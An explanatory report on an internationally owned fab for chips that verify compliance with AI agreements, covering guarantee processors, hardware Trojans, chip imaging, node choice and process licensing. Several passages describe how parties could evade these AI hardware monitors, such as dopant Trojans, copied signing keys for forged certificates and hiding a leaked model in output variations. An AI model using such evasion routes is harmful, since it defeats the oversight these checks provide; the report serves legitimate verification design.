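# Process technology, equipment and staff for an internationally owned fab making AI verification chips

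## What the fab would make and what it would need

A verification chip records or checks what AI hardware does, so that states with an agreement on AI can confirm that the others are keeping it. An agreement might, for instance, cap the computing power used to train a single model. Rival states would then depend on evidence that these chips produce inside each other's data centres. If neither side accepts chips from the other's manufacturers, an international organization could own a fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) on behalf of all parties. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from a small literature on verifying AI agreements, most of it from 2025 and 2026.

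### The guarantee processor

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one such chip, a small "guarantee processor" that would be added to each AI accelerator, the specialised chip used to train and run AI models. The processor monitors the accelerator's activity and signs a certificate if it complies with an agreed rule. The owner can show an inspector the certificate without revealing the model, data or code. Depending on the design, a secure enclosure around the hardware either shows visible signs of tampering or permanently disables the accelerator when somebody tries to get in.

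A rule might cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A large training run spreads over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, so enforcing the cap requires combining counts across chips. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guarantee processor starts at power-on with a fresh identifier and a count of zero, and it attaches its whole log of counts to all outgoing data. The receiving processor merges that log into its own and keeps the higher count for each source.

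The log keeps a separate figure for each source so that operations aren't counted twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each accelerator kept only a running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate figures give the correct total of 3,000. For a cluster with a million sources, the log takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators already exchange.

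To double-check a sample of the accelerator's work, the chip would ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell AI chip, though Petrie and Aarne say less might be enough. It needs cryptographic circuits, a reliable clock and a source of random numbers. It has to withstand attackers who briefly disturb its supply voltage to make it skip a security check. It should accept new rules only when enough of the parties have signed them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the design would take 10 to 40 person-years, and they want it open for anyone to audit.

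### Why a rival's chip is hard to trust

Even with an open design, a state must check that the factory built the chips as designed. A chip in the state's own data centres has access to the workings of its most valuable AI systems, and perhaps the power to switch them off, so a hidden change could leak secrets or cause a shutdown. A hidden change to a chip in its rival's data centres could make the chip sign false certificates.

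Engineers call a hidden, deliberate change of this kind a hardware Trojan, and it can be very subtle. Cankaya cites one demonstration in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Researchers altered only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, without adding circuitry or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

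*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) argues that inspecting a finished advanced chip cannot establish that it is free of tampering. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. Destroying a few samples gives only limited assurance about the chips in the data centre, because there is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical.

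How much this matters depends on how many bad chips a cheat needs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to the technical report, consider closely testing one random device in a thousand. That sampling has a 63% chance of catching at least one doctored device if there are 1,000 of them, but a 0.1% chance if there is only one. In an example from Harack and colleagues, one bad component inside a cluster's security boundary is enough to expose large amounts of unencrypted data.

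Harack and colleagues conclude that the parties may have to design and build critical verification hardware together. They expect fierce resistance to this at the leading edge of chipmaking. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and designers such as Nvidia depend on trade secrets that joint scrutiny could expose, and their home governments would also see a security risk. But verification hardware outside the AI chip, in network equipment for example, doesn't need the latest manufacturing technology, so they briefly suggest producing it cooperatively in older fabs. They list the prospects for this among the subjects for further research.

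They note that simple chips with large features can still be imaged reliably. A joint fab is therefore useful mainly for chips that are too complex to inspect after they are made but simple enough for an older fab to make.

Aarne and Petrie envisage an international body that would set a standard design, oversee production, and keep a registry of fabs, relevant chips and data centres. Member states could staff the body or monitor it, or the main powers could each carry out their own oversight. The body would supervise the factory through measures such as machines locked to the approved design and observers from each bloc on site. No one has tried such a system, but Aarne and Petrie judge that even an imperfect version would leave manufacturing a harder target than other points of attack.

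Their measures also assume a working factory. They would lock the machines, register some of them, and run background checks on staff. They don't cover where the factory would get its manufacturing process, who would sell it the machines, or where its engineers would come from.

Newer work has not filled the gap. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives its technical body the lead in research and engineering on chip monitoring, but this role does not extend to manufacturing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include tracking of chip production and three include fab inspections, but none of the categories is a jointly owned fab. This is weak evidence that nobody has proposed one, because the review left out papers on institutional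 design or on a single policy.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), by Ilhan, Withers, Gietz and Harack, is the closest work in subject. It surveys ways to check a chip during design and fabrication. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, reports the survey's finding that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. That finding is a reason to control as much of the production chain as possible, but it doesn't show how a group of states could acquire such a chain.

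### How a chip is made

Manufacture begins with a design file called the layout, which is a stack of drawings with one for each layer of the chip. Engineers describe the chip's logic in code, and software turns the code into the layout. Every manufacturing process has its own limits on how thin a line can be and how close two lines can sit, and its transistors behave differently from those of other processes. Engineers get this information from the process design kit (PDK), a set of files containing the design rules, models of how the devices behave, and a library of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of logic. A finished layout is therefore specific to one process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the work.

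The process node is the label, in nanometres, for a generation of manufacturing technology. The number once roughly matched the size of a real feature on the chip. Today it works more like a product name, and two companies' 28 nm processes are not interchangeable. A smaller number still means smaller, more densely packed transistors. A mature node is an older one, which in this report means 28 nm or larger.

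Next, a specialised workshop turns each drawing into a mask, a patterned plate used to print one layer of the chip with light. A chip on a mature node typically takes a few dozen masks. A secret change to a mask would affect every chip the fab prints with it.

The fab then takes blank silicon wafers, usually 200 or 300 mm across, and repeatedly puts them through the same loop of operations. One machine deposits a thin film of insulating or conducting material. Another coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer called resist. In lithography, a scanner shines ultraviolet light through the mask onto the resist, moving across the wafer until it has printed the pattern for hundreds of chips or more. A developer washes away part of the resist, leaving some areas bare. An etching machine then cuts into the film in those areas, or an implanter fires dopant atoms into the silicon there. A dopant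 Trojan would enter the chip during implantation. The fab then strips the resist, cleans the wafer, heats or polishes it where necessary, measures the result and starts on the next layer. The early rounds build the transistors, and the later ones build the metal wiring above them. The whole process has several hundred steps and commonly takes two or three months.

The process recipe is the full sequence of steps, with the machine settings, materials and tolerances for each. Engineers develop it by running wafers, measuring them and adjusting, and many of the settings suit the particular machines in a particular building. A fab can therefore have all the right equipment and still be unable to make a working chip.

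When the wafer is complete, a tester touches fine probes to each chip to check it electrically. The share of chips that work is called the yield. A saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, or dies, and a packaging line mounts each die in a protective case with external connections and tests it again. A verification chip needs one more step, because it must hold a secret key for signing its certificates. Harack and colleagues note that manufacturers often install such a secret after fabrication, with a different value for each chip. Anyone who copies the keys at that point can forge certificates without altering the chips.

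Many companies that sell chips own no fab. They send their design files to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry owns the recipe and writes the process design kit (PDK), and the customer never sees most of the manufacturing. An international organization could order its chips this way and avoid nearly every difficulty of running a fab, but its members would have to trust the foundry and the government with power over it.

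Owning a fab wouldn't secure the whole supply chain. Cankaya and colleagues describe attack routes that Ilhan and colleagues identified, including malicious design blocks from outside suppliers, dopant Trojans, and swapping one die for another during packaging. No later update can repair any of these. An organization that processed its own wafers but bought its masks, testing and packaging would still have to guard the work at each of those suppliers.

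### Two ways to do without a joint fab

Aarne and Petrie sketch an arrangement for blocs that are unwilling to collaborate. Each bloc designs and manufactures its own guarantee processor to a common specification. Every device contains one of each, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A Trojan in one chip then achieves little unless the other chip has a matching flaw. Countries outside both blocs can rely on the pair of chips as long as they believe the blocs aren't colluding. The security overhead rises from 5% to 10% in Aarne and Petrie's illustration, which looks bearable.

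Something has to compare the two outputs, and both sides have to trust whatever protects the comparison from tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures inside one another, each from a different bloc, but leave aside the details of the integration. Sabotage is also a problem. If any mismatch locks the device, each bloc can disable the other's AI hardware by having its own chip give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne recognise the danger of sabotage by a single compromised processor, and also describe a version with three processors that vote, which would let the device carry on when one of them misbehaves. The third chip would need a maker that both blocs believe is not working for the other side, and a joint fab could be that maker.

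Cankaya's working paper goes further, recommending that researchers largely give up on processors that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya writes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for inspecting nuclear weapons and failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips. The alternative is for each side to use its own chips and have the chips check one another.

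In outline, network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers and compute hashes of it. A hash is a short string that commits the owner to the data without revealing it. Only the hashes go to the inspecting side. They travel over an optical fibre with a passive splitter, which lets the owner see exactly what leaves. Later, the inspecting side picks hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre. At least three independent computers in the room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the computation and compare results before anything comes out. The parts that both sides must inspect are simple optical ones, such as splitters made of fused glass fibres. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspecting side can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1%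 of the records are false, however large the data centre.

Most of the system's components already exist, and Cankaya aims for deployment in weeks or months at under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware. A fab would take years to build, and there would be much less reason to build one if the system works.

It is not yet clear whether the verification system would work. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed the tapping gateway, say it still needs testing in hardware. A cheat could also hide information in the AI's ordinary answers, because small numerical variations leave room for it. They calculate that a cluster of 200,000 processors at full load could leak at most about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay of the computation would close that channel. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on a small model, using software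 not yet built for speed. Guards and sensors would have to rule out other routes, such as radio signals and power lines. The parties would also need an agreed way to tell cheating from a malfunction when a check fails, which the working paper does not specify.

The need for trustworthy manufacturing remains. Cankaya counts any processor as untrusted unless the state relying on it fabricated and assembled it at home. The United States and China can meet that condition with older technology, but most countries have no suitable fab and would have to rely on someone else's. The taps also only record, so they can help to show afterwards that a data centre broke a rule, whereas a guarantee processor in a self-disabling enclosure could stop the accelerator before the violation happened. Two powers that have their own fabs and are content to detect violations and retaliate might well manage without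 a joint fab. The case for one is stronger if the agreement includes states that cannot make their own chips, or if the hardware itself has to enforce the limits.

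## Choosing the process node and the output

States setting up a joint fab would have to agree on the chip's specification before they bought anything. The specification fixes how much logic and memory the chip needs and how fast it must run, which narrows the choice of process node. Each node has its own recipes, machines and pool of experienced engineers, so changing nodes late would mean redoing most of the preparation.

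Petrie and Aarne set 25 design goals for their system, several of which constrain the manufacturing process. The hardware has to run general-purpose code, store data confidentially and barely slow the traffic between accelerators. As a rough guess, they would accept an added cost of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. They also wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but a fab not yet under construction can't meet that date.

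A guarantee processor would probably be most secure inside the accelerator's main chip, because signals that never leave the chip are much harder for attackers to modify. But the same leading-edge fab would then make both the processor and the accelerator. A joint fab on a mature node can only make a separate chip to be attached afterwards. An attacker may find a separate chip easier to disconnect, so the design depends more on the secure enclosure around it.

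### What the chip has to hold

Existing security chips give an idea of the minimum. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the chip on which a device's other security features rest. Nuvoton makes the first version, which went on sale in Chromebook laptops, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). OpenTitan's datasheet lists a 100 MHz processor, 1 MB of flash memory (which keeps its contents without power), 128 KB of main working memory, and circuits for encryption, signatures and random numbers. The datasheet doesn't give the process node.

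Two other designs do have a published node. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes a research layout that fits OpenTitan and a host system into 7.28 mm² on GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process. The other design is the Baochip-1x, which TSMC makes at 22 nm. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer who helped design the chip, describes it in *Baochip-1x* on his blog, bunniestudios. The chip measures about 4 mm on a side, runs at 350 MHz and has 2 MB of working memory. Huang calls 22 nm relatively advanced for a security chip. It is also slightly smaller than the 28 nm limit for a mature node.

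The type of memory on the chip can limit the choice of node before the logic does. In the research layout, the flash controller took up about 35% of OpenTitan's area, even after the designers had cut the memory to 64 KB, while the largest cryptographic accelerator took 11%. Huang writes that flash has not scaled below 40 nm, so the Baochip uses resistive memory, which stores data as changes in electrical resistance. The Japanese company Renesas does sell car microcontrollers with flash at 28 nm, but OpenTitan's second generation also replaces flash with resistive memory so that it can use newer processes. Both kinds of memory add manufacturing steps, so the organization would need a version of the process that includes the one it chooses.

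The chip may not need to store its signing key. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, favours a circuit that regenerates the key from tiny manufacturing variations whenever the chip powers up. Nobody, including the manufacturer, would need to know the key. Bellemare wants more study of how well such circuits resist attack. The chip would still have to store some data while powered off, such as the version number of its current rules, or a cheat could reinstall an older and laxer set.

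No verification prototype shows which process node the chip needs. The one that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use from outside, which is a much easier job than the one they intend for the guarantee processor. Their preferred design puts the processor in the accelerator's data path, where it would have to keep up with links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, and existing security chips are far too slow for that.

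Double-checking the accelerator's work is harder still. A Blackwell chip performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the ideal share of 1/192 is about 23 trillion. Google's first AI accelerator, a 28 nm chip, performed 92 trillion on a die of up to 331 mm². If area scales with throughput, the guarantee processor would need about 80 mm² at 28 nm, and probably more, because Google's chip handled only whole numbers. A chip that only counts operations and signs certificates could be far smaller. The parties would have to decide early which of the two they want.

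### Whether inspectors can still check it

Joint ownership doesn't rule out a disloyal engineer, so inspectors would want to compare finished chips with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four real chips, at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. A red team altered ten standard cells in each chip's design file, so that the genuine chip looked tampered with by comparison. Four of the ten changes imitated replacing filler with a logic cell, and six imitated swapping one logic cell for another. Together, the four design files had 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

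To find them, the blue team milled and etched the silicon off the back of each chip to expose the transistor layer, then photographed the layer with an electron microscope and stitched the images together. Software searched the images for logic where the design had filler, and compared every other cell with a reference image of its type.

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised 360 false alarms on that chip, compared with six on the 65 nm chip.

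The misses at 28 nm could have come from blurred images or from different cells looking the same from the back. Blurred images would call for a better microscope or better software. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one of the researchers hoped that machine learning would catch the missed changes. But if the cells look the same, sharper images of the same kind won't help.

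Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images to separate the two. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, the small vertical connectors visible as bright dots, and combined up to 50 copies of each cell type to remove noise. They then scored the similarity of all pairs of cells that had the same width but different functions, with 1 meaning that every via matches. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three larger nodes and 0.5 at 28 nm, so the smaller cells really are more alike. Five pairs at 28 nm had identical via patterns.

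| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area imaged (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for swapped cells, Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
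| Swapped cells found, Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for swapped cells, Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| Pairs of cells with identical vias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The new method found all the swapped cells, but at 65 nm it raised many false alarms by mistaking bright specks for vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together because they fail in different ways. The perfect detection score is less reassuring because the red team placed its changes at random. A competent saboteur would pick a pair of cells that nobody can tell apart.

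Designers can avoid those pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types involved from a 28 nm processor design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A saboteur could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble anything in the design. Dorschel and colleagues also want manufacturers to adopt a design rule that requires a minimum visual difference between cells. An organization that controls its own cell library could do that, so the imaging results don't exclude 28 nm.

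The microscope is slow, however. At the study's pace, imaging a whole 25 mm² chip would take about 13 days at 65 nm and 39 days at 28 nm. Imaging also destroys the chip. Inspectors could therefore examine only a tiny sample, which could expose a doctored mask but probably not a few doctored chips among millions. The method also misses dopant Trojans. Some microscopy can reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across an entire chip.

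A quicker but coarser check uses infrared light, which passes through silicon. The Baochip's packaging lets its owner photograph the circuits from outside without damage. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026), Huang explains that the images can't resolve single memory cells at 22 nm but do show each memory block and its columns. An attacker could hide several kilobytes of memory in an uninspected chip, but Huang estimates that inspection lowers the limit to a few dozen bytes. He thinks a small custom addition to a memory block would definitely be visible at an older node and probably at 22 nm. Inspectors could use infrared on far more chips and send the suspicious ones to the electron microscope.

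Both checks need a trusted reference. Puschner's team compared images with a layout, but the parties would audit the code used to generate the layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned layout against that code as an open research problem.

### Who sells the machines

The organization would also want to buy its machines from more than one bloc, so that no single government could stop the fab by withholding them. This is hardest for lithography machines. Down to about 65 nm, a fab can print its finest layers with "dry" scanners, which have air between the lens and the wafer. At about 45 nm and below, it needs immersion scanners, which replace the air with water to sharpen the image. The established suppliers are ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan, both in countries allied with the United States. The Chinese company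 SMEE has offered a dry scanner for 90 nm, and Chinese firms have been working on immersion machines. Export rules are also stricter for smaller nodes.

An older node makes equipment easier to buy but uses more silicon. The four chips in Puschner's study held about 1.5 million cells per mm² at 28 nm, 870,000 at 40 nm, 310,000 at 65 nm and 220,000 at 90 nm. The comparison is rough because their designs differed, but it suggests that the same logic needs about five times as much area at 65 nm as at 28 nm, and about seven times as much at 90 nm.

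For a chip that only counts, logs and signs, 65 or 90 nm looks like the better choice, because flash is routine at those nodes and dry scanners are enough. A chip that reruns part of the accelerator's work would grow from 80 mm² to about 400 mm² at 65 nm, so it realistically needs 28 or 40 nm and immersion scanners.

### From chips to wafers

Chip size and demand determine how many wafers the fab must process. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a chip of area *S*, a common estimate of the number of chips is

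$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. A 200 mm wafer with 25 mm² chips gives 1,257 − 89, or about 1,170.

Some of these won't work. The simplest yield model, named after the mathematician Poisson, assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect kills a chip. With *D* defects per unit of area, the share of chips with no defect is

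$$Y = e^{-SD}$$

At 0.2 defects per cm², a 0.25 cm² chip has 0.05 defects on average, which gives a yield of about 95%. Each wafer then provides about 1,110 working chips. Ten million chips a year would take about 9,000 wafers, or 750 a month.

The verification literature gives the scale of individual projects and clusters, but no total to compare with ten million chips. Baker and colleagues want to oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Cankaya and colleagues calculated leakage for a cluster of 200,000 processors, and Petrie and Aarne sized their log for a million sources. With one verification chip per accelerator, ten million would equip ten clusters of a million accelerators each. A system that taps whole groups of servers would need fewer.

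Demand would probably peak early, while owners fitted chips to accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that accelerators stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the launch of a new generation. If owners replaced a stock of ten million about that often, the fab would need to make about three million chips a year, or 225 wafers a month.

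A wafer yields fewer working chips when the chips are larger, because fewer fit on it and each is more likely to contain a defect. The table assumes 200 mm wafers and 0.2 defects per cm².

| Chip area | Chips per wafer | Yield | Wafers a month for 1 million chips a year | Wafers a month for 10 million chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm² | 1,170 | 95% | 75 | 750 |
| 50 mm² | 570 | 90% | 160 | 1,600 |
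| 100 mm² | 270 | 82% | 380 | 3,800 |
| 175 mm² | 150 | 70% | 810 | 8,100 |

The 50 mm² row is for a chip about the size the OpenTitan research layout would be at 90 nm. The last row is for a 25 mm² chip from a 28 nm process, redrawn at 90 nm. This figure is pessimistic because memory and connection pads don't grow as much as logic.

Wafer size also depends on the node. Fabs use 200 mm wafers mostly at 90 nm and above, and 300 mm wafers for nearly everything smaller. Making ten million 25 mm² chips a year would take only about 325 of the larger wafers a month.

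A new fab with inexperienced staff might have far more than 0.2 defects per cm², and a small chip leaves much more room for this. At one defect per cm², the 25 mm² chip needs about 920 of the 200 mm wafers a month instead of 750, which is tolerable, while the 100 mm² chip needs 8,400 instead of 3,800.

### What such a small volume implies

Commercial fabs are much larger than a verification-chip fab needs to be. TSMC and three European companies are building one in Dresden, Germany, with a planned capacity of 40,000 wafers (300 mm) a month at 28 nm and below. About three days of that capacity would be enough for a year's supply of 25 mm² verification chips. Research pilot lines, where institutes try out new processes, are closer to the right size. They typically process a few hundred to a few thousand wafers a month, although few institutes publish exact figures.

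Throughput would therefore hardly affect how many machines the fab needs. With 30 masks per chip, 750 wafers a month require 22,500 lithography passes. A scanner that exposes 100 wafers an hour could finish them in 225 hours, less than a third of the month. The fab still needs at least one of every type of machine in the recipe, and most would stand idle much of the time, which makes each chip expensive. If the fab has only one machine of a given type, a breakdown can stop all production, so the organization would have to buy duplicates it rarely used or stockpile finished chips.

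Low volume would also slow learning. Engineers find the causes of defects by comparing many wafers, and a fab that runs 750 a month processes as many in a year as a fab the size of the one in Dresden processes in about a week. The organization could fill the spare capacity with chips for other customers, but this would bring outside designs and more people into a building whose purpose depends on tight control. A foundry would also earn little in royalties from 9,000 wafers a year, so it would need some other reason to share its recipe.

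## Licensing a process from a commercial foundry

The most direct way to get a working process is to license one that already runs in another company's fab. The licensee pays the owner for the right to use the process and for help installing it. Companies usually keep these contracts secret, but American securities filings contain a few, with the prices blacked out. In Chartered Semiconductor and Motorola's *Technology Transfer and License Agreement* (1999), Motorola agreed to transfer three generations of its logic process to a fab in Singapore. Jazz Semiconductor and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC's *Technology License and Transfer Agreement* (2003) covers the transfer of an American foundry's processes to a Chinese one.

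### Choosing a licensor

If a 200 mm wafer were worth $1,000 and the royalty were 5% (both figures are illustrative), the fab's 9,000 wafers a year would earn the licensor only $450,000 a year, so the organization would have to pay mostly up front or offer something else.

Jazz gave Hua Hong NEC an exclusive and largely royalty-free licence for an agreed territory because it wanted manufacturing capacity. The licence stayed exclusive only while the Chinese fab met Jazz's own need for wafers. Powerchip, Taiwan's third-largest foundry, needed money. It lost NT$2.28 billion in the third quarter of 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and expected NT$20 billion ($624 million) over four years from a technology deal with Tata Electronics of India, an average of NT$1.25 billion a quarter, or more than half of that loss. Foundries that Chinese competitors are undercutting on mature nodes are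 therefore promising sellers.

The licensor should already be making chips in volume with the process. Motorola planned to move each new process from its laboratory into one of its own production fabs and prove it there before starting the transfer to Singapore. The licensor's nationality also matters, because China could find it hard to accept a Taiwanese foundry and the United States could find it hard to accept a Chinese one.

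Choosing a foundry and negotiating a license can take a year or more. Tata and Powerchip signed their final agreement in September 2024, about seven months after the Indian government approved the plant. Another Powerchip project, in Japan, collapsed 14 months after the first memorandum.

### The terms of the contract

A licence normally limits which processes the licensee can use and where. Hua Hong NEC could use Jazz's technology only in its own fab and couldn't sublicense it, except to let customers design chips for that fab. Motorola barred its licensees from making certain processors for anyone except Motorola and its partner AMD. A verification fab could easily agree to make only verification chips, which would reassure a foundry that it wasn't training a competitor. The organization should also ask for the right to move the process to a second site, in case it loses the first.

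Motorola was to receive one payment at signing, further payments before it began transferring each of the two later processes, and another within 30 days after the Singapore fab qualified each process by showing in tests that it worked as specified. Payment after qualification gives a licensor a reason to complete the transfer. Motorola also took a percentage of revenue, defined as actual receipts or open-market value, whichever was greater. A clause like this would therefore apply even to chips that an organization gave its members free.

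A licence to use a process doesn't protect the buyer against other companies' patents. Motorola put its own patents in a separate agreement and offered only technical and legal help if a third party sued. Jazz promised to defend Hua Hong NEC in court, but capped the cost for chips that Jazz didn't buy. Jazz's technology also depended on software and know-how from other firms, and Hua Hong NEC had to get those firms' consent, at its own expense, before the licence took effect. Any such firm might refuse consent to a buyer backed by rival states.

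Under both contracts, the licensee owned the improvements it made, but the licensor could use them free of charge. Motorola's improvements also went to Singapore. A verification fab would need the right to refuse such updates, because each one is a change that inspectors haven't checked. Other licences restrict changes by the licensee. One in CapEdge, a database of company filings, forbids any improvement to one of the licensed processes.

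The termination clause is the most dangerous. Either company may end Jazz's licence for any part of the technology that loses its export approval. If Jazz did so, Hua Hong NEC would have to stop using that part immediately, return every copy, and let Jazz inspect the fab to confirm compliance. A government that withdrew an approval could thus give the licensor the right to shut down production, even if neither company had broken the contract.

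### The transfer package and the engineers

Motorola had to supply design rules, information for building cell libraries, a list of machines and the process flow, which is the ordered list of manufacturing steps. A complete package adds the settings for each machine, such as temperatures, gas flows and exposure doses. It also includes test structures, which are small patterns that a fab prints beside the chips and measures electrically. One structure might be a single transistor, and another might be a chain of thousands of vias that conducts only if every via works. The licensor provides the expected readings, so the new fab can tell which part of the process has gone wrong.

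The foundry can hand over the files within weeks. Chartered Semiconductor's contract with Motorola had a separate appendix for checking that Motorola had delivered everything it owed. But no checklist covers all of experienced engineers' habits, such as how long they leave a cleaned wafer before putting it in a furnace.

The licensee sends engineers to work in the licensor's fab, often for a year or more in total. Motorola agreed to make prototype wafers for its licensees during the transfer and to let their engineers help, so that customers would get early chips while the engineers learned the process. This stage fails if too few engineers go, if they quit afterwards, or if the host can't admit them. Admission is a particular risk for a fab with staff from rival states, because teaching them may require export licences for the know-how.

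### Matching the machines

Motorola left it to the Singapore fab to buy compatible equipment. Even two machines of the same model can give different results with the same settings, because their parts have worn differently or their gas supplies differ slightly. Engineers therefore run wafers through a few steps at a time, measure them, and adjust the settings until the results match the licensor's.

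A small error in the average can matter a great deal. Suppose a line should be 90 nm wide, give or take 9 nm, and its width varies from chip to chip with a standard deviation of 2 nm. Engineers judge the margin with the index

$$C_{pk} = \frac{\min(U-\mu,\ \mu-L)}{3\sigma}$$

where *U* and *L* are the upper and lower limits, *μ* is the average and *σ* is the standard deviation. They usually want at least 1.33. With an average of exactly 90 nm the index is 1.5, and about seven chips in a million fall outside the limits. If the new machine's average is 94 nm, the index drops to 0.83 and about 0.6% of chips fall outside. That seems harmless, but if a hundred independent steps were each this far off, and every miss killed a chip, nearly half of the chips would fail.

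For a mature process, installing and matching the machines might take six months to a year. It takes longer if an original model is no longer sold and the fab has to develop new settings for a substitute, or if the licensor won't share its measurements.

### Trial lots, qualification and yield

The fab then runs complete trial lots, usually of 25 wafers. To find a fault, engineers can split a lot, finish half of it in the licensor's fab and half in the new one, and look for the step where the results diverge. A full run takes two or three months, so three rounds of correction take six to nine months unless the lots overlap.

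Qualification also tests whether the chips last. A common industry test runs 77 chips from each of three lots at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and allows no failures. Passing gives roughly 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of all chips would fail under these conditions, because if 1% would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of 231 would be 0.99²³¹, or about 10%. If a chip fails, the engineers may have to return to the trial lots.

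Static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast working memory inside a chip, is a demanding test of a new process because it packs many tiny cells together. The Baochip has two megabytes of SRAM, which requires about 17 million cells. If one cell in ten million is faulty, the average chip has 1.7 bad cells and only about 19% of chips have none. Spare cells can replace some bad ones, but a process that can make single working transistors is still far from being able to make working chips.

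After qualification, a commercial fab commonly spends another year or two raising its yield. A verification fab could start deliveries earlier, because it would still be small with a low yield. Even at three defects per cm², the simple model from the previous section gives a yield of 47% for a 25 mm² chip, so ten million chips a year would take about 1,500 wafers a month instead of 750.

### Three deals under way

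Three licences signed since 2022 show how these stages go in practice. None of the fabs had reached commercial production by late 2026.

| | Singapore | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensor | TSMC | Powerchip | IBM |
| Licensee | VSMC (Vanguard and NXP) | Tata Electronics | Rapidus |
| Nodes | 130–40 nm | 110–28 nm | 2 nm |
| Public price of the technology | About $150 million | About $624 million over four years | None |
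| Engineers sent to the licensor | No public figure | About 200 | Over 150 |
| Planned output, 300 mm wafers a month | 55,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Year of agreement | 2024 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Original production date | 2027 | End of 2026 | Second half of fiscal 2027 |
| Latest production date | 2027 | Mid-2028 | Second half of fiscal 2027; AI chips in fiscal 2028 or later |

The Singapore venture has the clearest price. Evertiq's *VSMC set to acquire seven technology licenses from TSMC* puts the licences at about $150 million, an average of $21 million per technology and about 2% of the fab's $7.8 billion cost. But the buyers already had ties to TSMC. TSMC is a major shareholder in Vanguard, a Taiwanese foundry, and the main outside manufacturer for the Dutch company NXP, according to van Gerven (2024) in *NXP chips in for Singapore fab*. Vanguard has also held a TSMC process licence since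 2004, according to TSMC's *Material Contracts*. An organization without such ties should expect to pay more and need more help. In *VSMC celebrates breaking ground on 300mm fab in Singapore*, the Singapore government's investment agency, EDB, described the project as on track at its ground-breaking in December 2024.

Tata is a closer comparison, because it had never run a fab. Tata Electronics announced that Powerchip would help design and build the plant, license its processes and provide engineers to install them. The $624 million is about 6% of the project's roughly $11 billion cost. Tata had sent "a couple of hundred" people to Taiwan for training, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics Sends 200+ Personnel to Taiwan for PSMC Training*, and a person familiar with the project called talent the biggest gap.

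Production in India has slipped by about a year and a half. TrendForce's *Tata’s India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the fab will begin mainly with 90 nm. Tata replied that it had always planned to start with 55 and 90 nm and add 28 nm later. Powerchip's spokesman said transfers usually begin with the more mature nodes. A verification fab for simple chips could stop at 90 nm, but even with an experienced licensor, Tata will have taken almost four years to get from the final agreement to commercial production.

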